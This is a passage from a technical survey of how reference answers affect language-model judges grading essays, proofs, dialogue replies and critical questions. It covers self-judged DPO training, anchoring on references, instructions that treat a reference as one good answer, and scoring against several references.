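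In the first stage, each model learned to imitate the references through ordinary fine-tuning. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote five answers to each instruction and judged them itself by comparing every pair, for ten comparisons per instruction and 600,000 in all. These comparisons gave each answer an average score, and only the best and worst answers went into training.

The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

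$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model now gives to an answer, $p_0$ is the probability before this stage, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, scored the results by having a GPT-4 or GPT-4o judge compare each model's answers with GPT-4's. Higher is better.

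| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, scored by similarity to the reference (BERTScore) | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO, reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, RefEval judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, separate reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

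The RefEval judge beat the reference-free judge in all four columns, by 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest gain is about the size of the margin of error. RefEval also roughly matched ArmoRM, a reward model others had trained on preference data. But the reference-free judge alone produced most of the second-stage improvement. For Llama on AlpacaEval, it raised the fine-tuned model's score by 13.6 points, and the reference added another 5.6.

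When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead of DeepSeek-V3, RefEval's lead for Llama was 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. It would be strange for weaker references to help three times as much on Arena-Hard as DeepSeek-V3's did. The reference-free judge had improved the fine-tuned model by only one point on that benchmark, so the large lead may be due more to that run than to the references.

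The breakdown by task is more relevant to essays and stories. GPT-4o sorted the benchmark prompts into four categories. With references, both models improved substantially in coding and maths. On creative tasks, Llama still improved considerably but Qwen improved less. Shi and colleagues suggest that references are harder to use well in open-ended tasks, and that Qwen's lighter training had not prepared it to use them well there. A simpler possibility is that a reference story gives less information about what makes another story good than a reference program gives about what makes another program correct.

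Even Llama's result doesn't rule out a loss of variety. The benchmarks compare answers one at a time, so they wouldn't directly penalize a model that gave every story the same kind of plot. The five candidate answers also came from a model that had just been trained to imitate DeepSeek-V3 for two passes through the data, so probably few of them differed much from its references.

When an answer did depart from the reference, the selection rule could have magnified a slight bias, as GRPO can. If one of five equally good essays on the promise question disagrees with the reference, a judge that slightly favours the reference's position could prefer each of the other four, and that essay would become the rejected answer in training.

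### Questions the judge cannot answer

References may help weak judges most because weak judges can answer fewer questions themselves. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by separating the questions a judge could answer from those it couldn't. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. They corrected 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written. Six models answered all 200 questions, annotators marked the answers as correct or incorrect, and five of the models served as judges.

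The table shows agreement with the annotators, as Cohen's kappa, when the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own answer as reference | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
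| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, the judges were reasonably good on questions they could answer and poor on the rest. Phi-4 did no better than chance. A human reference closed most of the gap between the two kinds of question. Asking the judge to write its own reference first did not help on the questions it got wrong, and GPT-4o seems to have done worse with its own wrong answer in the prompt than with no reference.

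Whether a reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with human-checked GPT-4o answers. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references the researchers had edited to be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend that people check every reference, even if a model writes it.

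The human labels are also biased towards references. Annotators saw the reference and were told to treat it as correct even when they found an error in it. They were also told to mark an answer incorrect if it reached the right result through steps that disagreed with the reference. Some of the agreement between annotators and judges therefore comes from both following the same text. This does little harm for a lease calculation, because another route to the answer is rarely better. But if annotators graded essays under the same guidelines, they would fail every original argument, and the judge would still appear to agree closely with people.

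Judges without a reference err mainly by being too generous. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found that such judges tended to accept wrong answers in all three languages tested. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of a judge's correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, and the reversals generally agreed with human judgements on the subset that people had annotated. Even as a maximum, that figure shows how unreliable verdicts without a reference can be on unfamiliar questions. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

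Newer small judges still have trouble with specialist questions. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, of which 20.4% were correct. With the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 graded 99.4% of the answers correctly and Qwen3-8B graded 85.0% correctly. Without the key, neither Qwen3-8B nor the larger Qwen3-14B could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

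### Paragraph-length answers

Essays are longer than most of these answers, and long answers are hard for judges to compare even with a reference. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 questions from Chinese exams and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, on topics ranging from engineering to law and history. Every judge was given a reference and two paragraph-length answers, and could choose either answer or call a tie.

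GPT-5 matched the human label in 62.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 57.5%, compared with 79.9% for a separate group of people with doctorates. Part of the gap arose because the judges rarely called ties. When people had called a tie, GPT-4o did the same in only 9.2% of the English cases and 14.6% of the Chinese ones. But even with the ties removed, GPT-4o's accuracy was only 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the errors that Fan and colleagues examined came from misidentifying the key points or failing to discount irrelevant and incorrect material.

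LFQA-E always gives judges a reference, so it doesn't show how much the references helped. It also defines a good answer largely by its overlap with the reference. The annotators listed the key points in the reference, looked for similar statements in each answer, and chose the answer that covered more of them, which amounts to grading by a content rubric. An answer that was right for a reason missing from the reference could lose, and the benchmark would then mark a judge wrong for preferring that answer.

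In one example, the question is how police track down a fugitive. The second answer suggests checking the suspect's friends and family, setting up roadblocks, and tracing phones and card payments. GPT-4o chose the first answer. One reason it gave was that the reference describes credit card tracking as ineffective, but the reference doesn't mention credit cards. Fan and colleagues classify the verdict as an error about which points matter, but GPT-4o also marked the second answer down for a conflict with the reference that doesn't exist.

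### Which of these gains carry over to essays

A reference can help a judge check the parts of an essay that are right or wrong, such as its account of what Kant held, just as references helped GPT-4o grade answers to finance questions it couldn't answer itself. A reference can also help the judge notice a fluent essay that doesn't address the question, which is close to what LLMBar-Adversarial tests. In both cases, a departure from a good reference is often a mistake.

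The essay's position and main argument are different. Krumdick and colleagues could sort questions by whether the judge knew the answer, but nobody can establish whether a judge knows if a promise to a dead person still binds. The reference gives one defensible view, and treating it as knowledge the judge lacks produces the error that ComplexEval calls solution fixation.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a similar division when they asked judges to detect errors. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a correct reference summary alone did not help. Balanced accuracy was 0.552 with only the reference and 0.565 with neither the reference nor the article (chance is 0.5).

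Giving the judge the original article increased its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors. Adding a reference summary removed 82% of that increase, probably because the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. News summaries are much more constrained than essays, so the problem could easily be worse with a reference essay.

The same experiments suggest a way to keep the factual benefit. On a benchmark of factual claims, showing three judges the source text raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. The most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. For an essay on Kant, one could similarly show the judge the relevant passages from Kant instead of a model essay. The judge could then check quotations and paraphrases without seeing another writer's conclusion. Kumar and colleagues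 did not test this on essays, and it would not help in judging an essay whose quality depends on its reasoning alone.

Some essays have something like an answer key. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, gives three judges the case, a reference solution and the essay, then takes the median of their scores. Its stated reason for using judges instead of word-matching is that adequate solutions can express equivalent legal analyses in very different words. That reason covers differences in wording, but not a well-argued solution that reaches a different result. To anchor the judges' scale, the benchmark also has them score the reference solution, the solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts. A well-argued solution with a different result would be a useful fourth control, because its score would show how much the judges penalise disagreement with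 the reference.

Without a reference, the judge also loses some sense of scale, for essays as much as for factual answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that pointwise scores without a reference varied between runs and bunched near the top of the scale, because most answers look good in isolation. Showing the judge two answers together can reduce the bunching. A graded essay on another topic might also give the judge a scale without leading it to favor a particular position, since Lail and Markham's scored examples worked even when they came from unrelated tasks.

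## Telling the judge that the reference is only one good answer

To keep the benefit of a reference, a designer can leave it in the prompt and tell the judge that it is only one good answer. This takes the least work and computation of the four designs, because it adds only a sentence or two to the prompt and needs no extra judge calls, second reference or rubric. Most of the evidence on whether it works comes from mathematical proofs, where the judge has one solution and must give credit for other valid ones. That evidence mostly measures agreement with human graders, but it includes a few individual cases of novel proofs.

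### Wordings in use

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models, has a grader that marks answers to open-ended questions C (correct) or I (incorrect). According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the grader's default template shows the judge each question's stored "target" under the label "criterion". The label fits the page's example, which requires the answer to name Paris as the capital of France. But if a user stores a sample essay as the target, the label suggests to the judge that other essays should match it.

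Users can write their own template, so they can rename the field and add an instruction that the reference is only one good answer. They then also have to copy over the default template's protection against answers that contain fake instructions. This protection adds about 150 tokens to the prompt, far more than the new instruction would.

Instructions for proof graders more often mention other answers explicitly. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofAutoGrader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a grader for a university course on economics and computing. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) has a longer set of rules for alternative methods. *Reliable Fine-Grained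 Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* introduces ProofGrader, whose flexible prompt is called NORM.

| Grader | Allowance for other answers | Limit in the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ProofAutoGrader | The reference "demonstrates one valid approach" | Partial results generally earn nothing unless the grading guidelines mention them |
| Course grader | The sample solution "DOES NOT HAVE TO MATCH" the student's | The judge must pick one item from each category of a fixed rubric |
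| RefGrader | A different main step can count if it gives an equivalent insight | An incomplete alternative earns nothing, even if its core insight is correct |
| ProofGrader (NORM) | A valid alternative can earn the same points | The judge otherwise follows the marking scheme |

RefGrader's rules give a student partial credit for getting halfway to a solution by the expected method, but not for getting halfway by a different one. Telling the judge to accept other methods can't remove that difference while another rule in the same prompt creates it.

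### How unusual proofs fare

ProofAutoGrader's prompt includes almost exactly this instruction, that the reference is only one good answer. The grader runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and is given the problem, the reference solution, the grading guidelines and the proof. Luong and colleagues report that it was still sometimes too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions.

In one example, a model solved a geometry problem by a route absent from both the reference and the guidelines. The solution relied on a lemma that was false as written because it omitted the condition that a certain segment has a fixed slope. With that condition added, the lemma is easy to prove, and the rest of the solution was complete. A human grader gave the solution 6 points out of 7, while ProofAutoGrader gave it 0 and described the argument as fundamentally flawed.

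The judge was right that the lemma was false, but it treated an easily fixed error as fatal. Judges may be more likely to make this mistake when a proof takes an unfamiliar route, because the reference doesn't show which steps are easy to fix. But the judge was also prompted to be strict, and it might have given 0 to a conventional proof with a similar slip. We can't tell from one example whether the proof's novelty caused the low mark.

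Luong and colleagues averaged ProofAutoGrader's grades for each of 14 models, and the correlation with human averages was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. They also note that solutions completely outside an Olympiad rubric are rare, so these correlations, too, are weak evidence of how the grader treats such solutions.

RefGrader deals with alternative methods mainly by changing the reference. Mahdavi and colleagues collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum. A model groups the solutions by their main ideas, finds the group closest to the proof it is grading, and uses a solution from that group as the reference. It then breaks this solution into steps, designs a 7-point rubric and grades the proof. A proof by an unusual method can therefore get a reference that uses the same method, if someone posted such a solution on the forum.

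They tested the system on 90 solutions to IMO shortlist problems and on solutions from MathArena, a site that publishes human grades for models' competition proofs. On the shortlist problems, the average error was 1.76 points out of 7 with no reference, 1.58 with a matched reference, and 1.26 with the full procedure. On MathArena, the errors were 2.32, 2.27 and 1.49. Most of the improvement came in the last step, which added the solution analysis, the rubric and the rules on alternatives together, so we can't tell how much the rules contributed.

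The grader without a reference had mostly been too generous to incomplete proofs. Much of the improvement therefore came from lower marks for weak proofs, so it is weak evidence about whether good but unusual proofs received the marks they deserved.

### Comparisons of grading prompts

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation* comes closest to isolating the effect of the instruction. It kept the reference and marking scheme in the prompt and compared three sets of instructions. NORM allows valid alternatives to earn equal points, STRICT penalises any deviation from the marking scheme, and BASIC gives minimal guidance on using the materials.

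Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sentence. Moving from STRICT to NORM removes a penalty and adds an allowance, while moving from BASIC to NORM also adds guidance on the marking scheme. The benchmark also averages the judge's errors over all proofs, so it doesn't show how accurately the judge graded unusual ones.

The same data could support a better test. ProofBench contains 435 model-written proofs, graded by experts who were told to credit valid methods that differed from the reference. Someone could label the proofs that use a different method and check whether judges score them lower than the experts did more often than they do for the other proofs. Running this check with and without telling the judges that the reference is only one good answer would show what that instruction does, at least for proofs.

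The paper also compares judges given only the marking scheme with judges given both the scheme and the reference. Five of the six judges had a lower average error with the scheme alone. GPT-5's error was 1.02 points with the scheme alone and 1.06 with both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 1.14 and 1.34. Only o3 did better with both, at 0.96 instead of 1.07. The margins of error overlap for every judge, so the safest reading is that the reference added little when the judge already had the scheme.

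All six judges also gave higher marks on average, by 0.3 to 0.8 points, when they had the reference as well as the marking scheme. They could still have penalized a few unusual proofs without lowering the average. Dropping the reference wouldn't completely remove its influence, because a model had written each marking scheme from the reference solutions.

More recently, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared whole templates in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They tested four judges with the ProofGrader and ProofAutoGrader templates and a third from MathArena. They measured agreement with human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

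| Judge | ProofGrader | MathArena | ProofAutoGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

ProofAutoGrader came last with every judge, but this is not evidence against its "one valid approach" sentence, because none of the test solutions used an alternative method. Ospanov and colleagues made all 48 by inserting errors into the reference solution. ProofAutoGrader's original template also allows only the marks 0, 1, 6 and 7, which would put it at a disadvantage on a test that uses the whole range. With 48 solutions, most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

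Developers already train models with prompts of this kind. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write proofs, with rewards from a judge whose prompt they adapted from ProofGrader's. Each problem had its own marking scheme. One example gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. A correct proof that never considers boundedness gets full marks only if the judge gives credit for equivalent work.

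The trained model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, far more than other models of its size, so training with this reward improved its proofs. But the score doesn't show whether the model still used a variety of methods or had settled on the ones in the marking schemes.

### When an instruction fails to change how the judge uses a reference

*Judging Against the Reference* provides more direct evidence on steering a judge by instruction, though its judges relied too little on the reference, which is the opposite of anchoring.

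*Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct references with false ones and required judges to grade by them. Some replacements were random, such as an unrelated person's name, and others were plausible mistakes. Each judge graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The paper then subtracted the judge's accuracy with the false reference from its accuracy with the true one. A gap of zero means that the judge followed both references equally well.

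The team tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4o as judge. The first told the judge, partly in capitals, that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it must grade only by the reference. The second added worked examples, the third asked for reasoning before the verdict, and the fourth took a majority vote over several rounds of reasoning. The table gives the gap in percentage points, averaged over the four datasets.

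| Prompt | Random replacements | Plausible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Explicit instruction | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning first | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Reasoning and majority vote | 41.1 | 5.7 |

The explicit instruction closed about a third of the gap for random replacements and a tenth for plausible ones. Reasoning helped with plausible replacements but made the average gap slightly larger for random ones. In all 50 sampled cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the judge had used its own knowledge to override the reference.

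Most of the errors were rejections of answers that matched the false reference. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o correctly rejected 85.5% of the answers that conflicted with the reference, but accepted only 14.0% of those that matched it. The gap almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer. The judges could follow a reference, but tended not to when that meant accepting an answer they would otherwise rate as clearly false.

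An instruction that the reference is only one good answer might be easier for the judge to follow than the explicit instruction given to GPT-4o, which required it to accept something it would otherwise have judged false. The judge probably already treats a disputed question as having more than one defensible answer.

On the other hand, a judge with no firm view may rely more heavily on the reference. The gap was smallest on questions whose answers change quickly, where the judge's knowledge is presumably weaker. If disputed philosophical questions are similar, the reference will strongly influence the judge, and it will be harder for the instruction to counteract that influence.

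The prompt results may also be out of date. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and GPT-5 had gaps of less than three points with the standard prompt. A judge that follows a reference this closely might follow an instruction about it just as closely.

Yeadon and colleagues' test of physics judges gives some reason to doubt that telling a judge to accept other good answers works. The judges deferred to false solutions even though their prompt included an instruction to credit alternative methods. But the same prompt also called for strict marking, which may explain the result.

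### Why proofs may not predict essays

A judge can in principle grade a proof without the reference, by checking whether each step follows from the ones before. For proofs, the sentence "this is one valid approach" therefore has a clear meaning, which is that the judge should accept any argument that validly reaches the required result. Checking a proof this way is hard in practice. When Luong and colleagues gave models only the problem and the proof, the best model, o3, chose the correct one of four grades 54.0% of the time.

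An essay on whether a promise to a dead person is still binding has no such test. A judge told that other good essays exist still has to decide what makes them good, and its only example is the reference.

Good essays can also contradict each other, which valid proofs of the same theorem can't do even when they use different methods. RefGrader's rules build on this property of proofs by counting an alternative step as an error if it contradicts key facts in the reference. That rule is reasonable for proofs, but on the promise question it would fail the dissenting essay because that essay denies the reference's central claim.

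An instruction for essays therefore has to cover the conclusion as well as the method. A possible wording is: "This essay defends one answer to the question. An equally good essay may defend the opposite answer and reject this essay's premises. Use it to check facts, not to decide which conclusion is right." The rest of the prompt would have to be consistent with this wording. For example, RefEval's rule against content beyond the reference would contradict it, even though RefEval's stricter wording helped weak judges on ordinary tasks.

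These differences suggest that the instruction will work less well for essays than for proofs, though this isn't certain. Judges are trained on many essays on both sides of familiar debates, so a brief reminder that the other side can be argued well may be enough. Olympiad prompts also tell the judge to be strict about every gap, which an essay prompt doesn't have to do.

### A test that would isolate the sentence

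None of these experiments tests the effect of only adding the instruction that the reference is one good answer among several, and none concerns essays. A direct test would need pairs of good essays that take opposite positions on the same question. Human raters who had not seen a reference would confirm that the essays in each pair were about equally good. The judge would then score both essays with no reference, with a reference, and with the reference plus the instruction.

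Each question should have two references, one for each side, so that every essay agrees with one reference and disagrees with the other. Call the essays $A$ and $B$, and the references that share their positions $a$ and $b$. If $S_A^{a}$ is the score of essay $A$ when the judge sees reference $a$, the anchoring effect averaged over both references is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(S_A^{a} - S_B^{a}\right) + \left(S_B^{b} - S_A^{b}\right)\right]$$

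The no-reference gap in the earlier formula cancels because each essay serves in both roles. If the judge gives essay $A$ an extra half point regardless of the reference, the first bracket rises and the second falls by the same amount. Small mismatches in quality therefore do little harm.

The test also needs essays with known faults, to show whether the instruction merely makes the judge more lenient. The researchers could copy each essay and insert a serious error, such as a misreported source or a contradiction in the main argument. The judge should still score the faulty copy well below the original.

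Here is how the results might look, with invented scores out of 10:

| | Agreeing essay | Dissenting essay | Anchoring effect | Faulty dissenting essay | Penalty for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 7.3 | 7.3 | – | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Reference alone | 7.9 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Reference and instruction | 7.8 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 1.3 |

In this example, the instruction halves the anchoring effect, from 1.4 points to 0.7. But it also lowers the penalty for the fault from 1.7 points to 1.3, slightly less than the judge imposed with no reference. The reference had been helping the judge notice errors, and the instruction removed that benefit but only half of the anchoring effect. A designer with these results would do better to remove the reference. If the penalty had stayed at 1.7, the instruction would be worth adding.

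The required number of essays is manageable. If the instruction's effect on the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (also an invented figure), 100 questions would give a margin of error of about 0.3 points, small enough to detect a reduction of 0.7. Reducing the margin to 0.2 would take about 220 questions.

A further condition should replace the instruction with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as a note on where the sample essay appears in the prompt. Any change of wording can change a judge's scores, and this condition would show how much of the improvement came from the instruction's meaning. Testing several versions of the instruction would also help, because telling the judge to allow different methods may not change how it scores an essay that reaches a different conclusion.

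## Critical questions and dialogue replies: grading against several references

A designer can show the judge several good essays instead of only telling it that others exist. An essay that disagrees with one reference may then agree with another. This allows more kinds of essays to earn full credit, but not an essay unlike all the references. The evidence comes mostly from short texts, such as dialogue replies, translations and questions about an argument. Nearly all of it measures agreement with human judgments rather than the penalty on novel answers.

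### Highest score, average score or all at once

A judge can score an answer once with each reference. The designer then keeps the highest score or takes the average. If $s(y, r_i)$ is the score of answer $y$ with reference $r_i$ in the prompt, and there are $n$ references, the two rules are

$$S_{\text{max}}(y) = \max_i s(y, r_i) \qquad S_{\text{mean}}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(y, r_i)$$

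For pairwise comparison, the judge can give one verdict per reference, with the majority verdict taken as the result. Alternatively, one prompt can include all the references. This needs only one call, but the judge decides how much weight each reference gets.

The promise question is again the example, here with three references. In Reference 1, the promise binds because the dead person keeps a claim. In Reference 2, it binds because everyone benefits when people can rely on promises. In Reference 3, it doesn't bind because the dead have no interests.

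Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge adds one point when an essay makes the reference's argument, subtracts one for a different argument with the same conclusion, and subtracts two for the opposite conclusion. An essay that surveys the debate without taking a side keeps its score.

| Essay | No reference | Ref. 1 | Ref. 2 | Ref. 3 | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds: the dead keep a claim | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6.3 |
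| Doesn't bind: the dead have no interests | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Doesn't bind: nobody can grant a release | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Survey of the arguments, no side taken | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The no-interests essay matches one of the three references. Graded against Reference 1 alone, it would score three points below the claim essay, but the highest-score rule gives the two essays equal scores. Averaging doesn't, because two of the references share the claim essay's conclusion. Averaging also ranks the weaker survey essay first, because an essay that commits to one argument loses marks against every reference that makes a different one.

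The release essay matches no reference. Judged without references, it would tie for first place, but it comes last under both rules. It is two points behind the no-interests essay under the highest-score rule and 0.7 points behind under the average. The two essays' scores differ only for Reference 3, and averaging divides that difference by three. The highest-score rule therefore protects an essay that matches one reference, but it is harsher than averaging on an essay that matches none.

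Taking the highest score can also hide mistakes. If only Reference 1 discusses Kant, an essay that misquotes him may lose marks when graded against Reference 1 and still get full marks against Reference 3. A vote can penalize an essay for its position. If two of the three references condemn the broken promise and each biases the verdict toward its own position, an essay that excuses the broken promise loses two to one, regardless of its quality.

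### History: five replies to an emergency call

Researchers graded replies against several references before language models became judges. In 2019, software usually scored a chatbot's reply by how closely it resembled one human reply. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who reports a break-in to an emergency operator. The reference reply is "When was this break-in?" Asking whether anyone is hurt would be just as good, but that reply shares almost no words with the reference and asks about something else.

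Crowd workers wrote four more replies, deliberately different from each other, at each of 6,740 points in 1,000 conversations. Other workers rated 92% of a sample of these replies as appropriate, compared with 95% of the original replies. Each chatbot reply was then scored by its similarity to the closest of the five references.

To test the method, the researchers collected human ratings of 500 replies, some from chatbots and some from people. The table shows the rank correlation between those ratings and four similarity measures. BLEU-2, METEOR and ROUGE-L count matching words or phrases, and Vector Extrema compares numerical representations of meaning.

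| Measure | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Vector Extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Every measure improved, though even the best correlation was still weak. The results for human replies are more relevant to novel answers, because people's replies vary more than a chatbot's. BLEU-2 scored human replies below those of three of the four chatbots when it used one reference, but well above all four when it used five (0.164, against 0.106 for the best chatbot). On Vector Extrema, however, one chatbot still scored slightly higher than people.

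Gupta and colleagues also used the references to measure variety. For each reference $r_j$ they found the most similar of a system's $m$ replies, then averaged over the references:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le i \le m} s(y_i, r_j)$$

A system scores well only if its replies cover many of the references. With BLEU-2 as the similarity measure, this score correlated with human ratings of diversity at 0.21, compared with −0.13 for the usual method of counting distinct word pairs. If the references take different sides of a question, the same formula could show whether a policy still writes essays on every side after training.

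### History: ten paraphrases of one translation

Collecting human replies is expensive, so later researchers had language models write the extra references. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Div-Ref, a method in which GPT-3.5 rewrites each reference ten times, following instructions such as changing the sentence order, tone or formality. The next table shows how well each metric's scores correlate with expert ratings of Chinese-to-English translations. BLEU and ChrF count matching words and characters, BERTScore compares meanings, and BLEURT and COMET are neural models trained to predict human ratings.

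| Measure | Original reference | With ten rewrites, highest score | With ten rewrites, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.166 |
| ChrF | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.105 |
| BERTScore | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| BLEURT | 0.361 | 0.377 | 0.355 |
| COMET | 0.356 | 0.368 | 0.339 |

Taking the highest score improved all five measures, while averaging made three of them worse than using the original reference alone. A good translation resembles some of the rewrites but cannot match them all, so averaging lowers its score.

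The gains were largest for BLEU and ChrF, which can't recognise paraphrases, and smallest for the trained models, which often can. Tang and colleagues also report improvements for two language-model judges, one for translation and one for summaries, although one would expect these judges to gain little because they recognise paraphrases too.

### Why paraphrases are not divergent references

GPT-3.5 also rated 94.6% of the rewrites as keeping the meaning of their reference. That is a success for translation, because a good translation has to keep the meaning of the original, but for an essay question it means that all eleven references present the same position with the same reasons.

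Paraphrases could even increase the anchoring effect, because under the highest-score rule an extra reference can raise a score but never lower it. Ten rewrites of Reference 1 might raise the claim essay's score from 8 to 8.5 if one of them happens to use similar phrasing. The no-interests essay would probably stay near 5, since it contradicts them all, widening the gap from 3 points to 3.5.

*Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References* (Oh, Go and colleagues, 2023) added paraphrases of a reference quiz question and compared how much scores rose for questions that people had accepted and for those they had rejected. On a version of BLEU, accepted questions gained 0.227 and rejected ones 0.035. On METEOR the gains were almost equal, at 0.103 and 0.094, so extra references can also inflate scores without doing much to separate accepted questions from rejected ones.

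In their experiment, a wider gap was an improvement because the questions that gained less were worse, but on the promise question, the essays that disagree would gain less. Oh and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that paraphrasing one question ignores the other questions a teacher could reasonably ask about the same text.

Extra references are useful in practice if any of them would support an answer that the others count against. The extra replies to the emergency caller meet this test because their questions are about different things, but the rewritten translations do not.

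### Matching critical questions to a bank

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* gives a language-model judge references that differ in content. A critical question is one that exposes a weakness in an argument. Suppose someone argues that sunscreen is unnecessary today because a Dr Smith says nobody needs it in May. One critical question is whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care, and another is whether other experts agree.

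*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) uses 220 passages of real argument from sources including political debates and a discussion of airline policies. About 22 questions per passage came from Llama 3 and from templates based on argumentation theory. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question useful, unhelpful or invalid, with a kappa of 0.54 between annotators. The test set has 34 of the passages.

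To grade a new question, the judge receives the whole bank for that passage and looks for a question that asks for the same information. If it finds one, the new question gets the same label. If not, the new question gets the label "not able to evaluate".

Unlike an ordinary answer key, the bank includes bad questions, so a question can also lose credit for resembling a reference. People have already decided which questions in the bank are good, and the judge only has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. This should leave less room for the judge's own opinions.

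Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best judge at matching, had a kappa of 0.57 with people who did the same matching by hand. When judges labelled questions directly from written guidelines, without the bank, none had a kappa above 0.1 with the human labels.

That contrast overstates the benefit of the bank. The people who checked the new questions also looked for a match first and copied its label, so they and the matching judge often took their labels from the same bank. Judges labelling from scratch had to reproduce decisions on which trained annotators agreed only moderately. Still, a kappa near zero means those judges were little better than chance at recognising a useful question.

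#### A good question that matches nothing

Suppose a model's question is whether Dr Smith was talking about people who stay in the shade. This is a sensible challenge to the argument, but if the reference bank has nothing like it, the judge finds no match and the benchmark counts the question as not useful. Each model submits three questions per passage and earns a third of a point for each useful one, so this question earns nothing.

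About 35% of new questions matched nothing in the original bank. Most of these were poor, but people judged almost 10% to be useful. The paper doesn't make clear whether that is a share of the unmatched questions or of all questions. If it is a share of all questions, more than a quarter of the unmatched ones were useful.

When people also labelled the unmatched questions, Claude's kappa with the human labels fell from 0.57 to 0.28. The drop is presumably due in part to the label "not able to evaluate", which can never match a human label, even for a bad question that deserves no credit.

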